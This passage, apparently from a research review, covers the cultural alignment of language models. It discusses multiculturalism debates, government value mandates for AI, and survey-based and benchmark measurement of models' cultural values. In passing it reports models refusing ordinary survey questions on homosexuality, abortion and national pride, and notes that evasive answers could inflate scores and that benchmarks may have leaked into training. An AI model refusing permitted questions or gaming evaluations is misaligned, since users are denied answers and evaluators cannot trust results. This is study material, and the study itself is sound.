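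Ordinary training does not reliably produce any of the three. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, which pushes a model towards what the average rater prefers and treats disagreement as noise. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that this makes models less distributionally pluralistic. Researchers have since trained for pluralism directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model that learned to give a range of perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined several community-specific models with another that summarized their answers. None of these techniques gives a community any control, because the developer still chooses the population, the threshold and the permitted perspectives.

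### The argument for following local values

The case for adapting a system to the place where people use it has a simple form:

1. Communities have a claim to live by their own norms.
2. A system from outside that ignores those norms harms the community.
3. Therefore, the system should adapt to them.

Kymlicka gave an influential defence of the first premise in his 1995 book *Multicultural Citizenship*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that culture matters because of its value to individuals. It gives them options for how to live, and their self-respect is tied to the respect others show their culture. Members of minorities have less secure access to their own culture through no fault of their own, so he argues that fairness requires the majority to help protect it.

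Charles Taylor, another Canadian philosopher, goes further and regards some cultural goods, such as the survival of French in Quebec, as worth preserving in themselves. This difference matters in the hard case where a tradition fades while every user is content. Kymlicka wants to let people continue their practices for as long as they wish, so he would have little objection if families freely stopped making decisions together. Taylor could still count the change as a loss.

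Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need a particular culture. He argues that they need cultural materials, which can come from anywhere. Americans, for example, have drawn on the Bible, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales. Kymlicka replies that borrowed material becomes meaningful to people only once it is part of the shared language and practices around them. A patient deciding about treatment depends on what the relatives and doctors around her will understand and accept, even if Waldron is right that nobody needs a pure culture.

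Kymlicka wrote about minorities within democratic states, so his argument needs some adjustment before it applies to foreign software. The most useful part is his claim that a state cannot be neutral about culture, because it has to run its schools and courts in some language. A language model can't be neutral either, because any useful answer to the woman's question about her father has to assume something about who should decide. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many models lean towards the views of male, white, American, liberal and wealthy people. Even the majority in a small country may therefore be in a minority's position in relation to the companies that supply its chatbots.

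The second premise combines several kinds of harm. The woman might reject sound medical advice because it comes with an offensive suggestion. The community might gradually lose a custom that its members value. Taylor adds that people suffer real damage when others reflect back a demeaning picture of them. A mismatch alone doesn't guarantee any of these harms, because the woman might find the unfamiliar advice helpful. The likelihood of harm also depends on the alternatives. An app with ten competitors can affect a community's norms less than the only health service in that community's language can.

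The conclusion also requires the assumption that adapting the system would not do a greater wrong to someone else. That assumption is usually safe for knowledge and manners, since hardly anyone suffers when a chatbot gets a festival right or uses a polite form of address, but it is much less safe for values.

### Members whom the majority overrules

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that protecting a culture can mean protecting the power of some of its members over others. Her 1999 book with several critics, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, made the argument famous, and *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (Okin, 1998) sets it out at length. Okin argues that defenders of group rights treat groups as if their members were equal and pay too little attention to the home, where people pass on much of their culture and where much inequality between men and women arises. She observes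 that male elites around the world answer complaints about women's rights with "But this is our culture".

*Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk by Okin, describes an Indian woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years of marriage and left her without an income. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. After protests that the court had interfered with Muslim law, the government passed a law in 1986 that took this protection away from divorced Muslim women. Indian courts have since restored much of it. A chatbot that had followed local values as the community's most prominent spokesmen described them would have told her that she was owed almost nothing.

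Parekh, one of Okin's critics, replies in *Varied Moral World* that outside pressure can backfire, because a community under constant attack tends to close ranks and lose the confidence to change. He adds that nobody should judge a whole culture by its treatment of women alone. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin denies that she wants to eliminate cultures. She asks anyone considering a group's claims to consult its women separately, especially the young ones, who have the most at stake. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thinks this emphasis on the young "smacks just a little" of divide and rule. Even so, a ministry that consulted only elders would learn very little about what the rest of the community values.

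Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of group rights. He defends *external protections*, which limit what outsiders can do to a group, and rejects *internal restrictions*, which limit what the group's own members can do. A rule requiring the ministry to offer its service in a minority's language is an external protection, while a rule forbidding the chatbot to tell married women about contraception is an internal restriction, even if most of the community supports it.

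The line is harder to draw when a restriction is unintended. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, objects that Kymlicka focuses mainly on deliberate restrictions and gives too little weight to the side effects of protecting a group. If the chatbot follows custom by referring every woman with a medical question to her family, it may restrict women as effectively as a ban would. An assessor should therefore examine how the adaptation affects the group's least powerful members, whatever its purpose.

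The debate about leaving a group suggests a partial solution. Kymlicka reports that nearly all liberal defenders of minority rights insist on a right of exit. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that this right includes knowing what options the wider society offers. Okin considers that too weak, because sexist customs can make it impossible for a woman to leave even when she knows her options. On either view, a system that hides the options makes leaving harder. The ministry could have its chatbot suggest a family discussion by default but tell any adult who asks that the law allows her to decide alone.

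### When governments define local values

Governments may also define local values to suit themselves. Gabriel writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that governing a territory does not by itself give anyone the right to decide how people there use AI. Kymlicka notes that both democracies and dictatorships promote a national identity, which leaders can use to win support for public healthcare or for attacks on dissidents.

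China has the most explicit rules. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list has twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The same article bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image, and requires providers to prevent discrimination.

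In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical document that sets a test for the requirement. Developers must test the model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid these subjects. A national standard on the same requirements took effect in November 2025.

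A model that passes this test conforms to the state's account of Chinese values. To find out whether it matches what people in China value, a researcher would have to ask them. The list alone resolves little, since few governments would object to the words "democracy" or "freedom." Gabriel makes the same complaint about codes of AI ethics, where shared terms can hide deep disagreement.

Other governments have adopted narrower rules. In November 2022 Russia's president issued a decree listing the country's traditional values, and the next month a new law banned favourable portrayals of same-sex relationships for audiences of all ages, including online. In July 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology for suppliers to avoid. That order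 applies only to government purchases, but it also lets officials decide which values count as neutral.

UNESCO has tried to support cultural diversity while limiting what governments and majorities can do in its name. Its 2001 Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity calls defending diversity an ethical imperative, but says nobody may invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights or limit their scope. The 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which binds the countries that have joined it, contains a similar limit. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to examine how language technology affects culture, including whether it speeds the loss of endangered languages and dialects.

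Like Kymlicka's, this position protects cultures from outside pressure, but not at the expense of their members' rights. Its weakness is that the 2005 convention recognizes the right of states to protect cultural expressions within their territory, so it does less for a minority threatened by its own government.

### Rights that hold everywhere

Gabriel sees some appeal in aligning a system with the principles of the society that uses it, because people then live under rules they have endorsed. He gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some societies support oppressive or harmful practices. Even decent societies come into conflict when each follows its own moral common sense. And AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide into national versions. The third reason looks weaker than it did in 2020, because a developer can now adapt a model to a country with a page of instructions,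 although the underlying training stays the same.

He proposes looking for principles that people from different cultures can accept for their own reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. Human rights are his main candidate. One person may support them because human life is sacred, another because they are part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because they reduce suffering. Scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

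Okin disputes some people's view that human rights are simply Western values. She cites the 1995 UN conference on women in Beijing, where activists from poorer countries supported a programme that requires states to protect human rights whatever their cultural system. Bhabha is critical of Okin but also rejects the idea that liberal values are simply foreign to formerly colonized peoples. Assuming that they are would be an example of the essentialism that Narayan criticizes.

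Human rights leave many questions open, as Gabriel acknowledges. Rights against violence have wide support but don't bear on most of what people ask a chatbot. Rights to goods such as healthcare would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights doctrine also deals mainly with what states owe individuals, so someone has to work out what it requires of a machine. Human rights don't fully settle the woman's question about her father. A patient's right to information probably means that the doctor must not deceive him if he asks, but it may well leave the patient free to let his family hear the news first.

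### A question about homosexuality

Suppose people use the ministry's chatbot in a country where 90% of adults disapprove of homosexuality and sex between men is a crime, as it is in more than 60 countries. The right response depends on what the user asks.

A young man who asks about the law or how his neighbours are likely to react needs an accurate local answer, whatever one thinks of local values. A chatbot that drew only on information about California might encourage him to tell everyone, and he could lose his home or go to prison.

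If a man asks whether a doctor can cure his homosexuality, the answer should be the same everywhere. The World Health Organization stopped classifying homosexuality as a disease in 1990. There is no good evidence that attempts to change sexual orientation work, and there is evidence that they do harm. Whether a cure exists is a question of fact, even where many people believe in one. Under Kymlicka's distinction, an order to withhold this information would be an internal restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists sexual minorities among the vulnerable people whom group protections can leave exposed.

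If someone asks a chatbot for help reporting a gay neighbour to the police, the chatbot should refuse. The UN Human Rights Committee found in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994) that Tasmania's laws against sex between men violated the right to privacy. Tasmania's government had defended them partly on moral grounds.

The hardest case is the question "Is homosexuality wrong?" A chatbot steered to the national majority would answer yes. A chatbot that copied the population's distribution of views would say yes to about nine people in ten and no to the rest, regardless of whether the person asking was a frightened teenager. A chatbot that gave the range of reasonable answers would include the minority's view if a view needed 5% support to count as reasonable, but not if it needed 20%. The range would also change if the developer measured support across the whole world instead of the country.

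Gabriel's overlapping consensus is least useful where the ministry most needs guidance. Many governments reject the view that human rights protect same-sex relationships, so a principle that everyone had to accept might protect gay people from violence and little else. Gabriel also says developers may need to build in limits against oppressive practices even where those practices have wide support. That position is sound, but it is based on the harm the practices do rather than on agreement between cultures.

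In a defensible answer, the chatbot would report that most people in the country disapprove, often for religious reasons, that others there and elsewhere see nothing wrong, and that being gay is not an illness. It would neither endorse nor mock the majority's view. A devout user may still object that the chatbot treats a settled moral truth as an open question, and a gay user may object that it treats his dignity as open to debate. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral. The ministry can reduce the harm by consulting both kinds of user before it settles on the wording, but it will still have to decide between them.

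## Using value surveys to measure cultural alignment

Most studies of cultural alignment test only whether a model's answers match a community's values. They usually use a value survey, which asks samples of people in many countries the same questions about what they value. The best known, the World Values Survey, began in 1981 and ran its latest round from 2017 to 2022. Researchers ask a language model the survey's questions and look for the countries whose answers are most similar to the model's.

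This method avoids the expense of surveying people because their answers already exist, but the results are useful only if the instrument is reliable and valid. *Reliability* means that repeated measurements give the same result. *Measurement validity* means that the instrument measures what its users think it measures. An instrument can be reliable without being valid, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast.

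### From answers to a similarity score

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They gave each question to a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. For each country, they calculated the share of respondents who had chosen each option. They then compared the two:

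similarity = average over all questions of [1 − JSD(P, Q)]

JSD(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

KL(P, M) = sum over all options of p × log₂(p ÷ m)

P is the model's distribution of answers, Q is the country's, and M is the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD) is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

In one question, people choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If we assume for simplicity that the rest went to democracy, the midpoint between the model and the Americans is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. The KL divergences of the model and the Americans from this midpoint are 0.27 and 0.15, which average 0.21. The square root of that average is 0.45, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity of 0.55. The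 same calculation gives 0.22 for Russians.

The model is therefore closer to Americans than to Russians. But the formula gives a similarity of 0.63 between Americans and Russians, so on this question Americans are more similar to Russians than to the model. A model can be closer to the United States than to any other country and still match Americans poorly.

The formula also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" gets a similarity of 0, the same as one that always answers "strongly disagree". Many studies use the Wasserstein distance instead. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) explains that this distance accounts for how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match.

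### Ten questions on one map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on a map of the world's cultures by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map is based on ten survey questions, on:

- happiness;
- trust in other people;
- respect for authority;
- signing petitions;
- the importance of God;
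- whether homosexuality is justifiable;
- whether abortion is justifiable;
- national pride;
- the most important aims for the country;
- the qualities children should learn at home.

To draw the map, researchers average each country's answers to each question and put the ten averages on a common scale. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of these ten numbers that capture the most variation between countries. The first two sums become the axes. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which stress physical and economic security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

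Applying the same weights to a model's answers gives it a position on the map. Tao and colleagues measured the model's bias towards or against a country as the straight-line distance between the model's position and the country's. The map is easy to read, but two models can share a position and still answer individual questions differently.

All five GPT models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Durmus and colleagues found that their model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2026) tested ten American, European and Chinese models on 63 questions in 11 languages. Among the 11 countries compared, the models' answers leaned towards those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, so the pattern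 is only roughly Western.

The developer's location does not seem to explain the pattern. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on the populations of those three countries, and none fitted its home country best. The Chinese model's answers for Chinese people were the worst match in the study.

### Three assumptions behind the results

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined whether such results are stable, whether results on some issues extend to others, and whether prompts can steer a model towards a culture.

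Researchers tested the stability of the models' answers by asking 180 questions and changing only the presentation, either reversing the order of the options or requesting the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing a list could therefore shift an answer by more than a country typically differs from the average of all countries.

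The models also gave unstable ratings to cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of Hofstede's six dimensions.

To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer dimensions. They did this with the countries' published scores and with scores from models answering on each country's behalf. With only a few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. This was also true of the human data, so it is a weakness of short questionnaires, not of language models in particular. The match improved with more dimensions, but some improvement was inevitable because five dimensions contain most of the data in the full six.

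Khan and colleagues tested steering by telling models to answer as people from 15 countries would. With a prompt based on earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. When software optimized the prompt on half of the questions, the ratio was still 1.94. They conclude that people in one country are a better guide to people in another than a model is.

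This gap may be exaggerated because the dataset contains national averages rather than individuals' answers, and averages of thousands of people tend to be closer together than single sets of answers. Even so, the results give the health ministry little reason to think that one line in the prompt would make its chatbot answer like the country's citizens.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original test made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Without a neutral option, they too found that GPT-4o favoured some countries, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it every time. Neither version shows the model's true preference, because a forced choice can produce a meaningless ranking and a neutral option can hide a bias that would matter when the model has to choose.

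### Noise and signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's apparent position on the cultural map is noise. They put the ten map questions to twelve models and varied two things. First, they repeated the same prompt with ten random seeds, which control the element of chance in a model's output. Second, they used 30 versions of the prompt, combining ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question, they calculated:

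noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much the model's answers vary across seeds, the second how much they vary across prompts, and the third how much the average answer to the question varies across models. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the signal.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, rated its national pride on a scale from 1 to 4. Its answers had a standard deviation of 0.48 across seeds and 0.50 across prompts, while the standard deviation between models was 0.70. The ratio of the first two combined to the third is 0.98 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4.

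The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Three more cases had no ratio because a model refused to answer. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride, so neither model could be placed on the map. Models tend to refuse the sensitive questions on which cultures differ most, so these gaps are not random.

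A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. The least affected model moved by only 0.1 units.

The figure of 42% depends partly on how Nguyen and Ahmad combine the two kinds of noise. They add the two together, which they describe as conservative. The usual method for independent sources of error is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For Qwen2.5-7B, that gives a combined noise of 0.69 instead of 0.98, and a ratio just below 1.

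A more important choice is to define the signal as the spread between models rather than between countries. Suppose twelve models all rate the justifiability of divorce between 8 and 9 out of 10, while national averages range from 2 to 9. A model whose answers vary by a point would fail the test because the noise exceeds the differences between models, but it would still clearly be closer to the most permissive countries than to the strictest.

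A low ratio can also make a model look more consistent than it is. When the researchers reworded the prompt for the question on homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 versions. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models disagreed so much with one another on that question.

The 42% therefore shows how hard it is to tell models apart, for instance to establish that one is more traditional than another, but not how often noise would prevent an assessor from telling which countries a model resembles. The spread between countries, which Khan and colleagues used, is a better yardstick for that. The shift of 2.4 units is the most extreme case, but it is stronger evidence against the map than the 42% because it can be compared directly with distances between countries.

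The models still leaned Western, in that all ten with a position on the map were in the self-expression half. This is a fairly weak test, since several Latin American countries are in that half too, and the models were widely scattered within it, from 0.88 to 6.05 on the horizontal axis and from −1.72 to 3.96 on the vertical axis.

Most of the twelve models are small or old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026), a study of more than thirty models, found that larger models trained to follow instructions were more consistent overall, but that consistency varied greatly from question to question. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten recent models each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15%.

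Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio tests reliability, not validity. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) show how much the two can differ. They told JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, to answer as various Saudis and Americans. Its answers were almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.997 out of 1.

The gap between JEV's Saudi and American answers differed from the gap between the two countries' published Hofstede scores by about 60% of the published gap. Most of the error came from one dimension, long-term orientation, on which JEV ranked the two countries in the wrong order.

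### Scores with a missing constant

Hofstede's survey has a flaw that better prompts cannot fix. It calculates each of the six dimensions from four questions. The formula for power distance, which is roughly how far people accept unequal power, is:

power distance = 35(m₇ − m₂) + 25(m₂₀ − m₂₃) + C

Here m₇ is the average answer to question 7, and so on. C is a constant that researchers choose to bring the scores into a convenient range. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that the constants behind the published national scores are unreported, so researchers cannot compare a model's score with a country's.

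The published scores for power distance are 40 for the United States and 95 for Saudi Arabia. Suppose a model's answers give a score of 0 before a constant is added. Adding 40 would make its score match the United States exactly, while adding 95 would make it match Saudi Arabia. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) rescales models' scores to run from 0 to 100, like the published ones. This makes the numbers look comparable but does not recover the missing constants.

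Asseri and Asseri avoid the problem by comparing differences between Saudi and American scores. A constant that is part of both scores disappears when one is subtracted from the other. On individualism, JEV's Saudi answers in English scored 74 points below its American ones, compared with a gap of 66 points in the published scores. This comparison is fairer but still rough, because the published scores come from different samples and periods.

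### The same question in different countries

Comparing countries with a value survey depends on people in each country answering the same question. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that they don't always do so. One item in the World Values Survey asks whether casual sex is justifiable. The German version refers to fleeting relationships with frequently changing partners, and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. An engaged couple who sleep together would fall under the Arabic question but not the German one. If Egyptians seem stricter than Germans, part of the difference may come from the translation.

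Translation affects models too. When Asseri and Asseri asked JEV the questions in Arabic instead of English, its answers covered about 30 percentage points less of the published Saudi–American difference. Changing the language of the instructions and respondent description had little effect.

Even a perfectly translated survey may not be comparable across countries, since people in different countries can interpret the same words or use the same scale differently. Wightman and colleagues cite researchers who warn that the World Values Survey's value scales can't be meaningfully compared between countries, except among advanced post-industrial democracies. Studies of the values questions in the European Social Survey have found them more comparable across countries.

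A question can also change meaning when an AI model answers it. When asked how important leisure is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", on the grounds that an AI does not need leisure. The second answer is reasonable but does not reflect cultural values. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore analysed only answers to prompts that told the model to reply as a human or as a person from a particular country. Many earlier studies did not do this.

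### Differences within a country

Wightman and colleagues compared their ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They gave each person a score for agreement with each model. For a single question, the score is:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

They then averaged the scores over the questions that every model had answered. Average agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, a difference of 0.09. Protestants agreed with the models more than Muslims did, by 0.05, and people who felt financially comfortable agreed with them more than people who were struggling, by 0.04. Agreement also rose with education. The Western lean therefore partly reflects a lean towards richer, better educated and less religious people within each country.

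The gaps between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues adjusted for 15 social factors, such as age, income and religion, so differences in population make-up do not explain them. Depending on the model, a person's country explained 7% to 28% of the variation in agreement, about as much as the 15 factors together. Country and social factors combined explained at most 43%, so most of the variation had other sources.

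The results also depend on the choice of questions. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, country explained much less of the variation for most of the models. National differences may therefore be greater in opinions on public issues than in basic values.

Agreement scores like these can reward bland answers. If equal numbers of people choose each of a question's five options, a model that always picks the middle option scores 0.76 and one that always picks an extreme scores 0.60, although neither represents the population better. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement and also tended to choose the middle. Wightman and colleagues checked for this effect and found that it did not explain their main results. However, a developer could still raise a model's score by making it more evasive.

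The ministry could therefore conclude little from a good match with the national average. That average might reflect the values of urban speakers of the largest language, while the people who depend most on the chatbot are poorer, more religious and speak another language.

### Telling a model which country to represent

The simplest way to reduce a model's Western lean is to name a country in the prompt. Tao and colleagues found that this brought the later GPT models' answers closer to the survey results for 71–81% of countries. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that naming the country helped more than asking in its language, and that doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt.

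A model's answers can match a country's survey results more closely on average and still rely on stereotypes. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians said it was unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 74%, far above the survey figure, and the model explained its answer with generalizations about traditional Russian families and Orthodox Christianity. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn noticed cruder examples, such as a model that began several of its answers as a Russian with the word "Comrade".

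*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models do better. The study put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 countries and seven languages. Some prompts simply asked the question in a local language. Others also stated that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to the human answers, compared with asking the plain question in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the model moved further away.

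| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than telling the model to answer as a local. It reduced GPT-5.4's average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The distance could not have reached zero, because the model gave one answer to each question while people disagreed. If 62% of a country answers yes and 38% answers no, even the best single answer is 0.38 away. The improvement was therefore more than a fifth of what was possible.

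The gains were greatest on religion and in countries whose values differ most visibly from those of English-speaking countries, such as Jordan and Egypt. The models did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. Their answers for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little or not at all. The models seem to capture broad contrasts between cultures better than finer ones. Specialized models for Arabic, Russian and Hindi did not beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at prediction.

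This is more encouraging than Khan and colleagues' results, but Wedgwood and colleagues measured only whether a model moved in the right direction. Khan and colleagues measured whether it ended up close to real people, and a model can move in the right direction without ending up close.

The ability to predict is also of limited use to the ministry, because its chatbot has to give advice. In addition, the effects were smallest for the prompts most like ordinary use, in which the user writes in a local language or mentions a country.

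Retraining can have side effects. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained a Polish model on the five groups whose answers it had predicted worst, and its error fell by 17%. But the groups it predicted worst changed from American groups to elderly Chinese people.

### What surveys can still do

Khan and colleagues do not think that surveys of models are fundamentally invalid, and they are right. Critics have shown that a model's exact position is uncertain, but different models have leaned in the same general direction across different questions, languages and scoring methods. If their answers were pure noise, the models would have been scattered across the whole map.

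Asking many questions also reduces noise. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 answers has a tenth of the error of a single answer, which is a reason to trust a survey of several hundred questions more than a map based on ten. But averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. For example, Nguyen and Ahmad found that the friendly and combative tones both tended to push models towards self-expression and secular values.

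They also suspect that the Western lean comes at least as much from how researchers question models, usually with a few multiple-choice items in English, as from the training data. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the lean persisted in 11 languages, which answers part of this objection. Models may also have memorized the World Values Survey, since its questions and results have been public for decades. Wightman and colleagues used a different survey and still found that the models fitted richer, more Western countries better. Multiple choice is harder to rule out as a cause, because nearly all of these studies use it. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) found that GPT-4o's fit with German values changed with how tightly the prompt restricted its answers.

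Researchers can easily fix several problems by reporting a range of positions instead of a single point, keeping the survey's original wording, and trying at least one other tone. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans before collecting data, so that they cannot pick the prompts that give the most striking result. They also recommend that others try to overturn the findings by changing the method.

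Nguyen and Ahmad would also exclude questions on which a model's noise-to-signal ratio is above 1. This would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model, often including the one on abortion, which is among those that best distinguish cultures. Reporting results with and without the noisy questions would be safer.

Other researchers are improving the human side of the comparison. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) give the model each imaginary respondent's values, as measured in surveys, instead of their age or nationality. Yao and colleagues ask people for their own answers and for the answers they think most people in their culture would give. These can differ. For example, most people in a community might privately want doctors to tell a dying patient the truth but believe that their neighbours would object. A model that had learned what people say about their culture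 could reproduce the mistaken belief instead of the actual preference.

The ministry could run its own small survey, asking 400 randomly chosen speakers of each of the six languages about situations the chatbot will face, such as whether a doctor should tell a man's family that he is dying before telling him. Each percentage would then have a margin of error of about five points. The ministry could put the same questions to the chatbot in several wordings and compare its answers with those of each language group, and of the women, the young and the poor within it. If rewording a question changed the chatbot's answer by more than the groups differed from one another, the ministry would know not to rely on that question.

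## Testing what systems do and what they change in a culture

A model can match a country's answers on a value survey and still answer incorrectly when asked what snacks people there give their children. It can also express tolerant views but repeatedly portray Arabs as poor in the stories it writes. Even a system with neither problem could gradually change how its users write, speak or make decisions. Researchers have separate tests for a system's knowledge, its behavior and its effects on users, and the tests for effects are the least developed.

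### Questions about everyday life

The benchmark *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote the questions, which cover food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. One asks for a common snack for preschool children. For each country or region, five people, nearly all of whom had lived there for more than half their lives, answered each question from their own experience. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs. In 2024, models averaged 79% on questions about the United States and 12% on questions in Amharic about Ethiopia.

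*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) added 17 pairs of languages and places and held a contest for AI systems. The winner on short answers combined GPT-5.2 with a searchable collection of texts about each region. It averaged 59.5% on the new questions, no better than the older GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Its scores ranged from 82% for Singapore in English to 32% for Morocco in Arabic. It scored 48% on the Moroccan questions in English. For France and Japan, the local language worked better than English.

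The best system on multiple-choice questions averaged 94.8%. These questions are easier because the wrong options are answers from other countries, so a model may only have to recognize, for example, which snack sounds Moroccan. But the short-answer scores are probably too low, because software marks the answers by matching words. When people re-marked one team's Persian answers, the score rose by 18 percentage points. A local person might not get full marks either, since on average only about three of the five annotators gave the most common answer to a question in the original benchmark.

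Some systems scored perfectly on the old questions about China. Those questions had been online since 2024. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models on them, and therefore based the main results on the new questions.

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can beat chance on multiple-choice questions about culture without understanding the question. People described customs from their own lives, and an AI helper turned these into questions, such as what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). A program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

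In a harder version, the model judges each of the four options true or false and has to get all four right. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, fell from 90% to 61%, while people scored 92% on both versions. Some of that fall comes from requiring four correct judgments, since a model that judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 61% of the time. But the models also averaged 50% on questions with one correct answer and only 21% on those with more than one, so they often knew the best-known custom but not other common ones. For example, a model asked which utensils Chinese people use may accept chopsticks and reject spoons.

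### Language and local knowledge

A model may fail a community because it handles the language poorly or because it gets details of local life wrong. *Global PIQA* (2025) helps separate these two causes. More than 350 contributors, mostly AI researchers, prepared questions in languages they speak. One set has 103 questions translated from English on general topics, such as how everyday objects behave, with four options each. For the other set, contributors wrote 100 questions directly in each language, with two options each. Of these, 60% involve local foods, customs or other cultural details.

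In results from 2026, some leading models averaged over 90% on both sets. The best score was below 90% for only 6 of the 131 languages in the general set and 12 of the 136 in the local set. The raw scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns 25% on one set and 50% on the other. A standard correction is:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

| Language | General questions | Local questions | General, corrected | Local, corrected |
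|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye (Nigeria) | 33% | 65% | 11% | 30% |
| Idoma (Nigeria) | 37% | 75% | 16% | 50% |
| Lingala (Central Africa) | 92% | 72% | 89% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy (Madagascar) | 95% | 76% | 93% | 52% |

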